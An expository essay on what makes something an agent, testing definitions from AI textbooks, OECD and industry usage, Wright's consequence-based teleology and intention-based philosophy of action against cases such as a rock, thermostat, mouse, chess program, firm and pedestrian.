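# What makes something an agent, and whether more capable agents reach their goals more reliably

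## What must a definition of an agent explain?

In philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is roughly something that acts, rather than something that merely has effects. People are the standard example, and many writers would add animals, companies and some machines. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) notes a looser use in chemistry, where an agent is a substance that can cause or take part in a reaction. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the narrower sense in *Agency from a causal perspective*, where they treat agency as goal-directedness, or "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction". The words "as if" leave open the hard question of what separates a system that acts towards an outcome from one that produces the same outcome by chance.

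Whether more capable agents reach their goals more reliably depends on how we define an agent, since nobody can count how often a system reaches its goal without first saying what makes an outcome its goal. The definition also matters in practice. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that AI systems that pursue goals competently might be dangerous, partly because their behaviour can go wrong in situations their designers did not foresee.

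### Six test cases

These cases put pressure on any proposed definition:

- **A rock that blocks a pipe.** The rock happens to be exactly the right size to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues call it "accidentally optimal" for reducing the flow.
- **A thermostat.** It turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when the temperature is right. Its success is no accident, because someone designed it to do this, but its whole decision procedure consists of two rules.
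- **A trained chess program whose rule no longer changes.** Training adjusted the program until it won games, and then the engineers froze it. It plays well and learns nothing from the next thousand games.
- **A mouse seeking cheese.** The mouse chooses a direction on slippery ice and does not always end up where it meant to go.
- **A firm setting prices.** The firm picks the price that brings the most profit. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm found out, it would probably pick another.
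- **A person who tries and fails.** Russell and Norvig, in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, describe a pedestrian who sees an old friend across an empty street and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off a passing airliner and flattens the pedestrian halfway.

Defining an agent as anything that brings about an outcome would misclassify two of these cases, because the rock would count as an agent and the pedestrian would not.

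### Basic terms

Kenton and colleagues give exact numbers for their mouse example, which makes it convenient for defining terms. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and can choose to go left or right. It lands where it chose to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise.

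A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "go towards the stronger smell". A *goal* is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that someone claims the behaviour is directed towards; for the mouse, it is getting the cheese. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The mouse's utility is 1 with the cheese and 0 without it, so the utility function adds nothing to the goal. The two differ when there are more outcomes to compare. In Russell and Norvig's taxi example, many routes reach the destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper, and the goal of arriving does not distinguish between them.

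A utility function also lets us compare choices with uncertain results. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by landing right when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead (0.25 × 0.1), for a total probability of 0.70. If it goes left, the same calculation gives 0.30. Going right is therefore the best policy, though the mouse will still miss the cheese three times in ten.

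*Capability* is what a system can achieve when it applies all its abilities to a task. This mouse can achieve at most 0.70. A mouse that could smell where the cheese was before choosing would achieve 0.75, and one with claws that never slipped, but no sense of smell, would achieve 0.90. *Reliability* is how consistently a system reaches a given goal over repeated attempts and changed conditions. Suppose two mice are equally reliable until someone moves the cheese, so that it is now on the left nine times in ten. The mouse that always goes right drops from 0.70 to 0.30, while the one that notices the change and switches sides stays at 0.70. Engineers sometimes use separate words for consistency over repeated attempts and success under changed conditions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses "reliability" for consistent performance over time and repetitions, and "robustness"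 for success under altered conditions.

Finally, *goal-directedness* is the degree to which behaviour is directed at a goal, as distinct from how often the behaviour achieves it. On worse ice, the mouse will get the cheese less often, but its choices may be just as directed at the cheese as before.

Several accounts of agency rely on a *causal model*, a diagram of what influences what, with rules for working out what happens when someone changes part of it. The parts are variables, which are quantities or facts that can take different values. For the mouse, they are its choice, its position and its utility. Arrows show direct influence. One runs from choice to position and another from position to utility, so the choice affects the utility only through the position. Each variable has a rule that determines its value from chance and the variables with arrows pointing to it.

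An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, overriding the rule that normally determines it. For example, an experimenter might pick up the mouse and put it in the right-hand square. The mouse then has a 0.9 chance of getting cheese, whatever it chose, and its earlier choice doesn't change, because influence runs only in the direction of the arrows. Setting a variable therefore differs from observing it. Finding the mouse on the right is some evidence that it chose right, unless the experimenter put it there.

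An experimenter can also change a rule instead of a single value, for instance by moving the cheese for hundreds of trials in a row. The mouse then has time to learn of the change, and its policy may change too. The rock, by contrast, stays the same size when someone widens the pipe, and the water gets past. Kenton and colleagues build a formal definition of an agent on this difference.

### Why the textbooks count thermostats

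Russell and Norvig's widely taught definition is broad. An agent is "anything that can be viewed as" perceiving its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators, the parts that carry out its actions. Wooldridge, in a chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as a computer system situated in some environment where it can act autonomously to meet its design objectives, adapting a definition from his earlier work with Nicholas Jennings. He calls a system autonomous if it acts without intervention from people or other systems.

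A thermostat passes both tests. It senses the room's temperature and acts by switching the heater, and it pursues its designer's objective without supervision. Wooldridge accepts this result and says that any control system can be viewed as an agent. He also includes xbiff, a small program that monitors a user's incoming mail and changes an icon when there are unread messages. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, lecture slides based on Russell and Norvig's book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, include agents ranging from a thermostat to society.

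This breadth is deliberate. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, and they deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Poole and Mackworth similarly treat whether a system has goals as a modelling assumption that suits some uses and not others, even when the system is a dog.

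This definition works well for organising a textbook, but it gives little help with a disputed case because "can be viewed as" leaves the decision to the viewer. Wooldridge's wording, read literally, covers only computer systems with design objectives, so it leaves out the mouse, the firm and the pedestrian.

Wooldridge requires more of an *intelligent* agent. It must respond in time to changes around it, take the initiative in pursuing its objectives, and interact with other agents, which for him includes negotiating with parties who do not share its goals. The thermostat does not meet these requirements. The chess program fails at least the last one, as would a mouse that lived alone.

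### What "AI agent" means in 2026

Current usage is no more settled. In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a survey of existing definitions. According to a trade-press account, PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources that the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and autonomy is also common. Influence on the environment and the ability to adapt appear often but not always, and only four sources mention data or input. Most of the sources therefore omit the input that a sensor-based definition, like Russell and Norvig's, starts from.

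The OECD distinguishes autonomy from agency. PPC Land reports that it reserves "agency" for systems that can formulate goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt their strategy, and that it gives the thermostat as an example of something that operates independently but lacks this capacity. The OECD's own summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, gives a less demanding working description of "AI agents" as systems that perceive and act with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. Under these descriptions, a program that skilfully carries out whatever its user asks could be an AI agent and yet lack agency.

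AI companies also define agents differently. Lassiter and Bent contrast OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents by what they get done, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition is about what controls the work, and requires a large language model (a program trained to produce text) to direct its own process and its use of tools.

Some researchers have answered with stricter conditions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, requires a closed loop in which the system acts, observes the result and adjusts. This excludes a language model answering a single question and a script that runs the same way whatever happens. Bent requires lasting effects on the environment, a memory of its state, and goals pursued through multi-step planning. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction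 for Computer Science*, goes further and requires the system to generate its courses of action while running. He excludes, for example, a Kubernetes operator, a program that compares the actual state of a group of computers with the desired state and applies known corrections, much as a thermostat does with temperature. In his view, it only executes a policy that a developer fixed beforehand.

These conditions look too narrow to answer the general question, though they suit people who build and test software. Foster is concerned with environments for which nobody has supplied a complete model in advance. The rules of chess are such a model, so the chess program would not count as an agent however well it plans. Bent requires goals that adapt to the environment, which a program built only to win at chess does not have.

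The definition of "agent" can also affect which systems are regulated. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says the European Union's AI Act deliberately leaves the term undefined, since the Act regulates AI systems of every design. *Mind The Gap* (2026) warns that if regulators reserve "agentic AI" for the most advanced systems, simpler ones that already plan and act over many steps could escape the rules.

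### Four demands on a definition

**It should exclude accidental success.** This rules out the rock that happens to fit the pipe, but more is needed. If a plumber picks the rock out of a heap because it fits, the fit is no longer an accident, yet we would naturally call the plumber the agent, not the rock. The thermostat raises the same difficulty less obviously because, as Poole and Mackworth remark, an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. A definition has to specify whose goal the behaviour serves and how much of the surrounding process belongs to the system. With the chess program, someone must decide whether to judge the frozen program alone or together with the training that produced it.

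**It should allow agents to fail.** Russell and Norvig distinguish rationality, which maximises expected performance, from perfection, which maximises actual performance. The pedestrian was rational but unlucky. Wooldridge notes that even the thermostat can fail, since switching on the heater may have no effect if the door is open.

**A definition should not count everything as an agent.** This is difficult because a goal can be invented to fit any behaviour. If we assign utility 1 to whatever a system in fact does and 0 to everything else, every system maximises its utility perfectly, even a rock lying in a pipe. Russell and Norvig can accept this because they ask only whether the description is useful. Anyone who wants to distinguish agents from non-agents must restrict which goals may be ascribed, or ask for evidence beyond a fit between the goal and the behaviour.

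**It should help to predict behaviour in new situations.** Russell and Norvig describe the female sphex wasp, which drags a stung caterpillar to her burrow, goes inside to check it, and then pulls the caterpillar in as food for her young. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and carries on with the same plan, even after dozens of repetitions. The goal of feeding her young predicts her behaviour only as long as nobody interferes. The goal of profit is a better guide to the firm's behaviour, because it gives some idea of what will happen to the price when customers change.

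These demands conflict. Once a definition allows failure, success can no longer serve as proof that a system has a goal, and almost any system could again count as having almost any goal. Much of the disagreement between rival accounts is about what evidence should replace success.

### Behaviour and inner workings

Accounts also differ over whether to look for that evidence in a system's behaviour or in its inner workings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires, is usually read as defining agents by their behaviour. Richard Ngo's definition, one of the rival definitions that Kenton and colleagues list, requires particular inner workings, including self-awareness and planning.

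Russell and Norvig's terms for the two sides of this divide are *agent function* and *agent program*. The agent function specifies what a system would do after every possible history of observations, and the agent program is the mechanism that produces those actions. Very different programs can have the same function. For example, a chess program that looks up each move in a stored table could play exactly the same games as one that searches ahead. Under a purely behavioural definition, either both programs are agents or neither is.

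In practice nobody sees the whole table, which is infinite unless the histories have a maximum length, so inner differences can stay hidden for a long time. Russell and Norvig compare two automated taxis. One has a rule to brake when the brake lights ahead come on. The other works out that braking is the only way to avoid a collision. On a dry road they brake alike, so an observer who had watched them only in dry weather could not tell them apart. When it starts to rain, the second taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work, which changes all the related behaviour, but an engineer would have to rewrite many of the first taxi's rules by hand.

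Looking inside a system does not settle every case either. Russell and Norvig's simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If the agent gets a point for each clean square at each step, and dirt does not come back, they claim that no other agent can be expected to do better. Yet the program does not represent clean floors or points, so the machine has no goal if having one requires representing it.

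## What does it mean to explain behaviour by its consequences?

The vacuum cleaner in the two-square world sucks whenever its square is dirty. Sucking reliably cleans the square and makes the motor noisy, but only the cleaning helps to explain the behaviour. An engineer wrote the rule because following it cleans the floor, and would have written the same rule for a silent motor. In a *consequence-based explanation*, behaviour occurs because of what it tends to bring about. Such an explanation can be true even if the machine does not represent clean floors, and it still holds on a day when the bag is full and the floor stays dirty.

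The philosopher Larry Wright gave this idea its best-known form in 1973 and 1976. On his analysis, a system does B for the sake of an outcome G when it meets two conditions:

- *The tendency condition:* B tends to bring about G.
- *The because condition:* B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A farmer who sows just before a drought meets both conditions. Sowing tends to bring about a harvest, and the farmer sows because of that tendency, even though nothing comes up that year. The noise of the vacuum cleaner meets the tendency condition but not the because condition.

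Wright had a parallel formula for the functions of things such as organs and machine parts. The function of X is Z when Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. Godfrey-Smith, in *Functions*, calls the formula's simplicity its most striking feature, since philosophers in the 1960s had grown used to definitions at least six lines long. The drawback of this brevity is that Wright put no limit on what "because" may cover in either formula, and his critics exploited that.

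### Taylor and the cyberneticists

Wright built on Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (Koons, 1998) treats their views as a single account, but Taylor's wording was stricter. He said that behaviour with a purpose occurs because the goal requires it. An animal with two equally good routes to food doesn't need to take either one in particular, so Wright's "tends to bring about" fits more cases.

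Taylor's account also has an advantage, which Bennett describes in *Cognitive ethology*. Suppose an animal is placed and built so that doing a certain action soon would lead to G. Bennett argues that to explain its behaviour by G, we need a reliable generalisation over *all* such actions: whenever one of them would lead to G, the animal does it if it physically can. An animal whose goal is eating will kill when killing leads to eating, and climb when climbing does. One successful act is therefore poor evidence of a goal, and a variety of acts that would all lead to the same outcome is much better evidence.

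Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had started from machines twenty years before Taylor, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener's war work with Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay became central to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. It defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" by an observer as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the system stands in some definite relation to another object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that the quoted phrase is vague, and they clarify it with examples. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed to any final condition. A gun may serve its owner's purpose, but the owner can also fire it at random. A torpedo that steers towards its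 target has a purpose of its own.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the system's present state and its goal determines what it does next.

The three accounts treat causes differently. Taylor contrasted teleological explanation with the mechanistic explanations of behaviourist psychologists, and he thought that only evidence could decide which fits human behaviour. Wright saw no such conflict, since he took the "because" in his account to be an ordinary causal one. Rosenblueth and colleagues tried to leave causes out and talk only about behaviour. They did not quite succeed, because a signal that modifies a torpedo's behaviour is one of the causes of that behaviour.

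### How can a later outcome explain an earlier act?

Many people distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because an end comes after the thing it is supposed to explain. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) cites the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who attributed this distrust to the belief that teleology makes future events agents in their own realisation. Wright's analysis does not imply this. Under the because condition, B occurs because of a *tendency*, which can exist before it has any effect. An aspirin tablet, for example, has a tendency to relieve headaches before anyone swallows it. The tendency can influence the behaviour in at least three ordinary ways.

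One is feedback. Suppose a ship lies 20 degrees to the left of a torpedo's heading. The torpedo's sensor registers the angle, the rudder turns left, and the angle shrinks to zero. If the torpedo swings too far, the signal reverses and so does the rudder. Earlier events cause every movement of the rudder, and the hit, which comes last, causes none of them. Yet the torpedo turned left because that was the way to the ship, and it would have turned right if the ship had been on the other side.

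Feedback can also go wrong, so that a system guided by a goal still misses it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that overshoots a moving light, corrects too strongly, overshoots further on the other side and finally misses. They compare it to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

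Feedback is only part of the explanation, however. If a mechanic connected the rudder cables the wrong way round, each correction would turn the torpedo further from the ship. The torpedo responds to the ship's position but cannot respond to faults in its own steering. To explain why a signal from the left moves the rudder left, we have to refer to the engineers who designed it that way. Some behaviour is also too quick for feedback to guide. Rosenblueth and colleagues note that a snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after starting can change the movement.

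A history of selection or learning can explain cases like these. In an article for the online reference site Arbital, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a rat that has learned a maze. On an early run, the rat happens to take a series of turns that ends at food pellets, and the reward makes it more likely to repeat those turns. Yesterday's pellets are therefore among the causes of today's run, but today's pellets are not. We can still say that the rat takes this route because it leads to food, since the rat repeats the route because earlier runs along it led to food.

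Natural selection works similarly over generations. Spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, in the sense that spiders whose webs caught prey left more descendants. These explanations depend on the world staying much as it was. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection did not immediately respond when humans started using birth control, because it had shaped their genes in an environment without contraception.

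The remaining way is for the system to represent the outcome in advance. Yudkowsky's traveller goes to the airport because he wants to be in Oxford tomorrow, not because he likes airports. Yudkowsky says this requires predicting the outcomes of different actions, ranking those outcomes, searching for actions that should lead to the high-ranking ones, and carrying those actions out. The traveller's prediction comes before the journey and helps cause it, so it explains the trip to the airport even if the airline cancels the flight and the prediction turns out false. Alston's *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions* considers a similar view of everyday human action, on which someone opens the refrigerator to get some beer because they want beer and believe that opening it will help them get some.

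Yudkowsky calls a system that works by prediction a *consequentialist*, a use of the word unrelated to the moral theory. Natural selection is only a "pseudoconsequentialist", because it produces much the same effect without any model of the future. A program that learns the video game Pong by repeating whatever won last time is also a pseudoconsequentialist. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist, but only within chess.

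Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, describes an agent as a mechanism through which the future affects the past. He means that an agent models the results of its possible actions and chooses based on those results, so that in a sense the result causes the action. This is a good description when the model is accurate. But if the flight is cancelled, the traveller has still gone to the airport, because predicting the flight was enough to cause the trip.

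How a system comes to act for an outcome affects how it adapts when conditions change. The torpedo adjusts at once if the ship turns, but not if the torpedo's own rudder reverses. The rat adjusts to a new maze after some failed runs. A traveller who hears that the airport is closed can change plans without going there first.

### Missing and impossible goals

Israel Scheffler's 1959 article "Thoughts on Teleology" raised a difficulty for the cybernetic account. A cat may crouch at a mousehole, waiting to catch a mouse, when there is no mouse behind it. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a relation to another object, but here there is no such object and nothing to send signals. Defining the goal as whatever sends the signals does not solve the problem, because a torpedo that chased a noisy decoy would then have reached its goal when it hit the decoy.

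Wright's conditions avoid this problem because neither mentions a particular mouse. Waiting at mouseholes tends to result in catching mice, and the cat waits at them for that reason. But whether the conditions are met depends on how we describe the behaviour, since waiting at *this* mousehole will never catch anything. The cat's history helps us choose the description. If the cat learned to wait by catching mice at other holes, then the behaviour that its past successes explain is "waiting at mouseholes".

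Impossible goals are harder for Wright's account. For centuries people tried to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, which mathematicians have since proved impossible. No series of steps tends to produce such a square, so the tendency condition fails, although these people were obviously trying. In *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, Nissen objects that Wright cannot account for goals like this. Nissen also thinks that intentional human action in general does not fit the because condition. The man at the refrigerator acts because he *believes* that opening it will get him a beer, whether or not it will.

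A defender of Wright can answer part of this. The man believes there is beer in the refrigerator because there usually is, so a real tendency explains his belief and, through it, his act. This answer does not work for someone trying to square the circle, which is impossible. To cover that case, we have to amend the analysis so that B may also occur because the system *expects* it to bring about G. The change is reasonable, but it means that representation is no longer just one of three options. Past success cannot explain the pursuit of something that has never happened, and an impossible outcome produces no signals, so a system that pursues such an outcome must have some representation of it.

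Nissen also claims that Wright fails to remove the threat of backward causation when explaining the behaviour of nonhuman things. This seems mistaken at least for the rat, because only past pellets help cause its behaviour.

### The gas leak and the stick

Other objections suggest that Wright's conditions are too broad. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices poisonous gas leaking from a hose. The gas knocks him out before he can seal it. The leak tends to make him unconscious, and it continues because it has this effect, since he would otherwise have stopped it. Yet nobody would say that the hose leaks *in order to* knock him out.

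The philosopher Mark Bedau discusses a similar case, in which a stick floating down a stream catches against a rock. The stick creates a backwash in the water flowing around it, and the backwash pins it to the rock. The stick keeps creating the backwash partly because the backwash holds it in place, so the stick seems to meet both of Wright's conditions, with staying put as its goal.

Boorse aimed his example at Wright's formula for functions, but it works just as well against the formula for behaviour. In both examples, an accident has an effect that happens to keep it going.

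The usual solution is to require a history of selection. Earlier webs led to today's webs by catching prey, but the leak happened only once, and no earlier leaks led to it by knocking out scientists. But this requirement may be too easy to satisfy. Bedau imagines a lifeless world in which a population of crystals undergoes natural selection, though nothing there seems to happen for the sake of anything. Buller (1998) discusses a real example in *Etiological Theories of Function*, a survey of theories that derive a thing's function from its causal history. A segregation-distorter gene spreads by disabling sperm that carry the rival version. The gene is common because it disables these sperm, but many biologists would hesitate to call that its function. One response is to count an effect as a function only if it helped the organism that contains the gene.

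In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau prefers to ask whether the outcome is good for the system. This separates a woodpecker hunting for grubs from a pendulum returning to rest, since both end up in a predictable state but only the woodpecker gains from it. The stick gains nothing from its rock either. The test rightly excludes the pendulum and the stick, but it also wrongly excludes a torpedo, which gains nothing from exploding, and the many cases in which people pursue things that are bad for them.

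Bennett's generalisation offers a simpler reply. If someone moves the stick a metre away from the rock, the stick floats off and does nothing else that might pin it somewhere. If someone seals the hose, nothing else in the laboratory starts to release gas. But a woodpecker that finds no grubs in one tree goes to the next.

The generalisation alone would not exclude the pendulum, which swings back towards its resting point from whichever side we push it. The because condition does exclude it. Without friction the pendulum would never come to rest, but gravity would still pull it back towards the middle exactly as before, so its swinging back does not depend on any tendency to bring it to rest. Together, the two requirements exclude the leak, the stick and the pendulum without any claim about what is good for a machine. They make flexibility a matter of degree, so there will be borderline cases,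 such as the thermostat, which has only two actions.

### What "best explained" adds

Wright's conditions specify what makes a consequence-based explanation true. In practice we rarely see the causes, so we have to compare this kind of explanation with others that fit the same behaviour. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on how AI researchers should use the term, proposes calling behaviour goal-directed when the pursuit of a goal explains it better than the alternatives. The alternatives may be other goals, or explanations with no goal, such as a reflex or a fixed rule.

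Comparing explanations by their accuracy can mislead. The essay gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "It wanted sugar" is a fair explanation, but "it wanted to be in the trap" fits what the wasp did even better. Similarly, a weak chess player who loses most games may look like someone trying to lose.

The essay's remedy is to add the system's limitations to the explanation. Suppose that an animal gains 2 points from eating a good berry and loses 100 from eating a poisonous one, and cannot tell them apart. If one berry in twenty is poisonous, eating a berry loses it about 3 points on average (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1). An observer who can tell them apart would think the animal foolish for refusing good berries. Once we include its poor eyesight, the goal predicts that it will refuse every berry.

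Limitations make it easier to save a favourite explanation, and they can make it too easy. With enough false beliefs, any behaviour at all could be an attempt to win at chess. This is why simplicity matters: each added limitation has to count against the explanation. "It wanted sugar and did not recognise the trap" is more complicated than "it wanted to be in the trap", but it also explains why wasps visit jam jars and ripe fruit. (Researchers have turned such comparisons into numbers, with the goal's predictions scored against chance.)

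Two explanations that were equally accurate can stop being so when conditions change, as happened with the two taxis when it rained. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, another essay from the debate about AI risk, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by working out its moves from the rules and the other by looking them up in a table. If someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anybody. "It is trying to win" still predicts what the first program does, but the second is better explained as following its table.

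A test like this is fair only if the system can detect that something has changed. If nobody gave the first program the new rules, it would lose too, for lack of that information. We would also need to rule out goals invented to fit the system's behaviour, such as "play according to this table", and the essay explicitly leaves open how to do so.

Skill affects the comparison too. Yudkowsky observes that we might describe a weak chess program as one that likes to move its pawns. He claims that for a program far stronger than any human, no such description ever takes priority over "it makes the moves that will win". Eric Rogstad objects in a comment on the article that two superhuman programs might have recognisable styles, one daring and one cautious. Both could be right, because when several moves win equally well, style can determine which one the program plays. A program's style would count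 against Yudkowsky's claim only if the program kept to it even when that meant losing the game.

It is also unclear whether "best explained" describes the system or our ignorance of it. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* notes that people who learn how a system works often find a better explanation than its goal. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself. Someone who knows this can predict that it will cope badly with tricks it never met in training, which doesn't follow from "it is trying to win". The goal was the best explanation available to people who knew nothing of the training, and it remained useful for ordinary games. To find out whether it was also true, we would have to look at what caused the behaviour, as Wright's because condition requires. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper,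 takes a step towards this by proposing tests that intervene on a system to tell whether it has a mechanism that stores information about a goal or only appears to have a goal.

### Verdicts on the six cases

The **rock** fails. The fact that it would stop the water does not explain why it entered the pipe, so stopping the water is not its goal. But the blocked water presses on the rock and may wedge it more tightly, which makes it similar to Bedau's stick. On Wright's two conditions alone, it might count as blocking the pipe for the sake of staying there. Bennett's generalisation excludes it, since a rock removed from the pipe does nothing to get back in. Even a rock that a plumber chose for its fit has a function in Wright's sense but no goal.

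The **thermostat** barely passes. It turns the heater on because doing so tends to warm the room, both through feedback and because a designer chose the arrangement for that result. But if an electrician connected it to a cooling unit by mistake, it would chill a cold room indefinitely, so it responds to consequences only in a very narrow way.

The **chess program** passes even though it no longer learns. Training kept the settings that led to wins, so the program makes its moves today because similar moves won games during training. If it also searches ahead, its predictions about the current position give a second explanation. Without search, it resembles the rat running a familiar maze.

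The **mouse** also passes this test, even if it slips on the ice. It goes right because going right tends to get it the cheese. We cannot tell from its choice alone whether it learned a habit or expects to find cheese there.

The **firm** passes, but its price could have come about in more than one way. Its managers may have predicted which price would bring the most profit, or they may have raised and lowered it until profits stopped rising. Or they may never have thought about profit, and rivals with worse prices went bankrupt. In that case, profit explains why firms with this price are still in business but not anything this firm did, and we should not expect the firm to change its price when its customers change.

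The **pedestrian** passes the test, because crossing a street tends to bring people to friends on the other side, and he crossed for that reason. The falling cargo door doesn't change this. Suppose instead that the person across the street was a stranger who looked like his friend. Crossing would then not have brought him to his friend even if no door had fallen, and his expectation of finding his friend there best explains why he stepped off the kerb.

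## Does agency require intentions, or interests of the system's own?

Most philosophers of action think an agent is something that can act intentionally, and that it does so when its beliefs and desires cause its behaviour. For example, a pedestrian steps off the kerb because he wants to greet his friend and believes that crossing the street will let him. A thermostat has no beliefs or desires, so on this view it is not an agent. Other philosophers start from very simple organisms. A bacterium presumably has no beliefs either, but it can starve, so what it does can be good or bad for it, whereas nothing a thermostat does is good or bad for it.

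### Acting for a reason

The intention-based view goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* credits both with the idea that action in general depends on intentional action. Suppose you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar. Alerting him was unintentional, but it is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". If you had tripped and hit the switch with your elbow, the event would not have been intentional under any description, so it would not have been an action.

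Anscombe and Davidson also thought that acting intentionally means acting for a reason. A reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it, as when the pedestrian wants to greet his friend and thinks crossing will let him do so.

Davidson then added a claim about causes that Anscombe did not accept. Suppose the pedestrian was hot and the far pavement was in the shade. He then had another reason to cross, but he may not have crossed for that reason. Davidson argued that the pedestrian crossed for whichever reason *caused* him to cross. The resulting view, which philosophers call the standard theory, is that an action is intentional if it is caused in the right way by mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view. Many philosophers now include intentions among these mental states, because long-term plans seem to involve more than beliefs and desires.

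The standard theory and a consequence-based definition agree about the pedestrian, since an expected consequence explains why he crossed. They disagree about the mouse. If it goes right out of a habit that cheese has rewarded, it meets Wright's conditions regardless of its mental states, but the standard theory requires it to have a belief about where the cheese is. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, which would exclude mice. Others ascribe beliefs to animals when doing so best explains their behaviour. That can be hard to establish because, as the philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued, a drive that represents nothing may sometimes explain what an animal does as well as a desire would.

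### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself found a gap in the theory. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the weight and danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands go slack and the other man falls. The climber's mental state caused the movement he intended, but he didn't let go intentionally, or perform any action at all.

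Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right mental states cause the right movement in the wrong way. The chain can also go wrong later. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a man intends to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While driving to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man is acting, since he is driving a car, but he reaches his goal by coincidence.

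Impossible goals seemed to require amending the consequence-based analysis to allow for behaviour that occurs because the system *expects* it to bring about an outcome. The climber is a problem for this amended analysis too, since his grip loosened because he had realised what loosening it would do.

Bennett's requirement that a variety of acts would all lead to the same outcome helps here. Suppose the rope ran through a clamp that the climber had to squeeze to release the other man. His nerves would still have made his hands go slack, but the other man would have stayed on the rope. A climber acting on his intention would have squeezed. So it isn't enough for an intention to cause a movement; the movement also has to depend on what the person intends to do. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out "the right way" in full and came to treat the theory as giving only necessary conditions.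 Later philosophers have proposed several solutions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes this as the theory's most serious and persistent problem.

Some critics think the theory demands too little even when the chain is normal. An addict may take a drug because of a desire he wishes he didn't have. David Velleman concludes that, because we can disown our motives, beliefs and desires can cause an action without the person really taking part. Alfred Mele replies that such a person does take part, but defectively. Mele's reply seems sufficient for deciding what counts as an agent, since the addict, whether or not he is free, plainly takes some part in what he does, unlike the rock.

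### Guidance, and the spider

Harry Frankfurt drew a different lesson from these cases in "The Problem of Action" (1978). The standard theory identifies an action by what happened before it. Frankfurt thought we should instead ask whether the agent is guiding the movement while it happens. An agent can guide a movement without intervening in it. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the driver is still guiding the car because they are ready to step in if something goes wrong.

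Frankfurt pointed out that animals other than people can guide their movements. When a spider walks across the ground, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls the strings so that the legs move in the same pattern, the spider isn't moving them. Raising your arm differs in the same way from having someone lift it for you, and we can draw this distinction without deciding whether spiders have beliefs.

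Guidance resembles the feedback that steers a torpedo, and to that extent Frankfurt agrees with the consequence-based accounts. But he also requires the guidance to come from the agent. When the light fades, your pupils widen, which serves a purpose, and a mechanism in your body controls how far they widen. Frankfurt denies that this is an action of yours. He offers little help in distinguishing guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism inside it, which is especially difficult for a thermostat because it has no parts except mechanisms.

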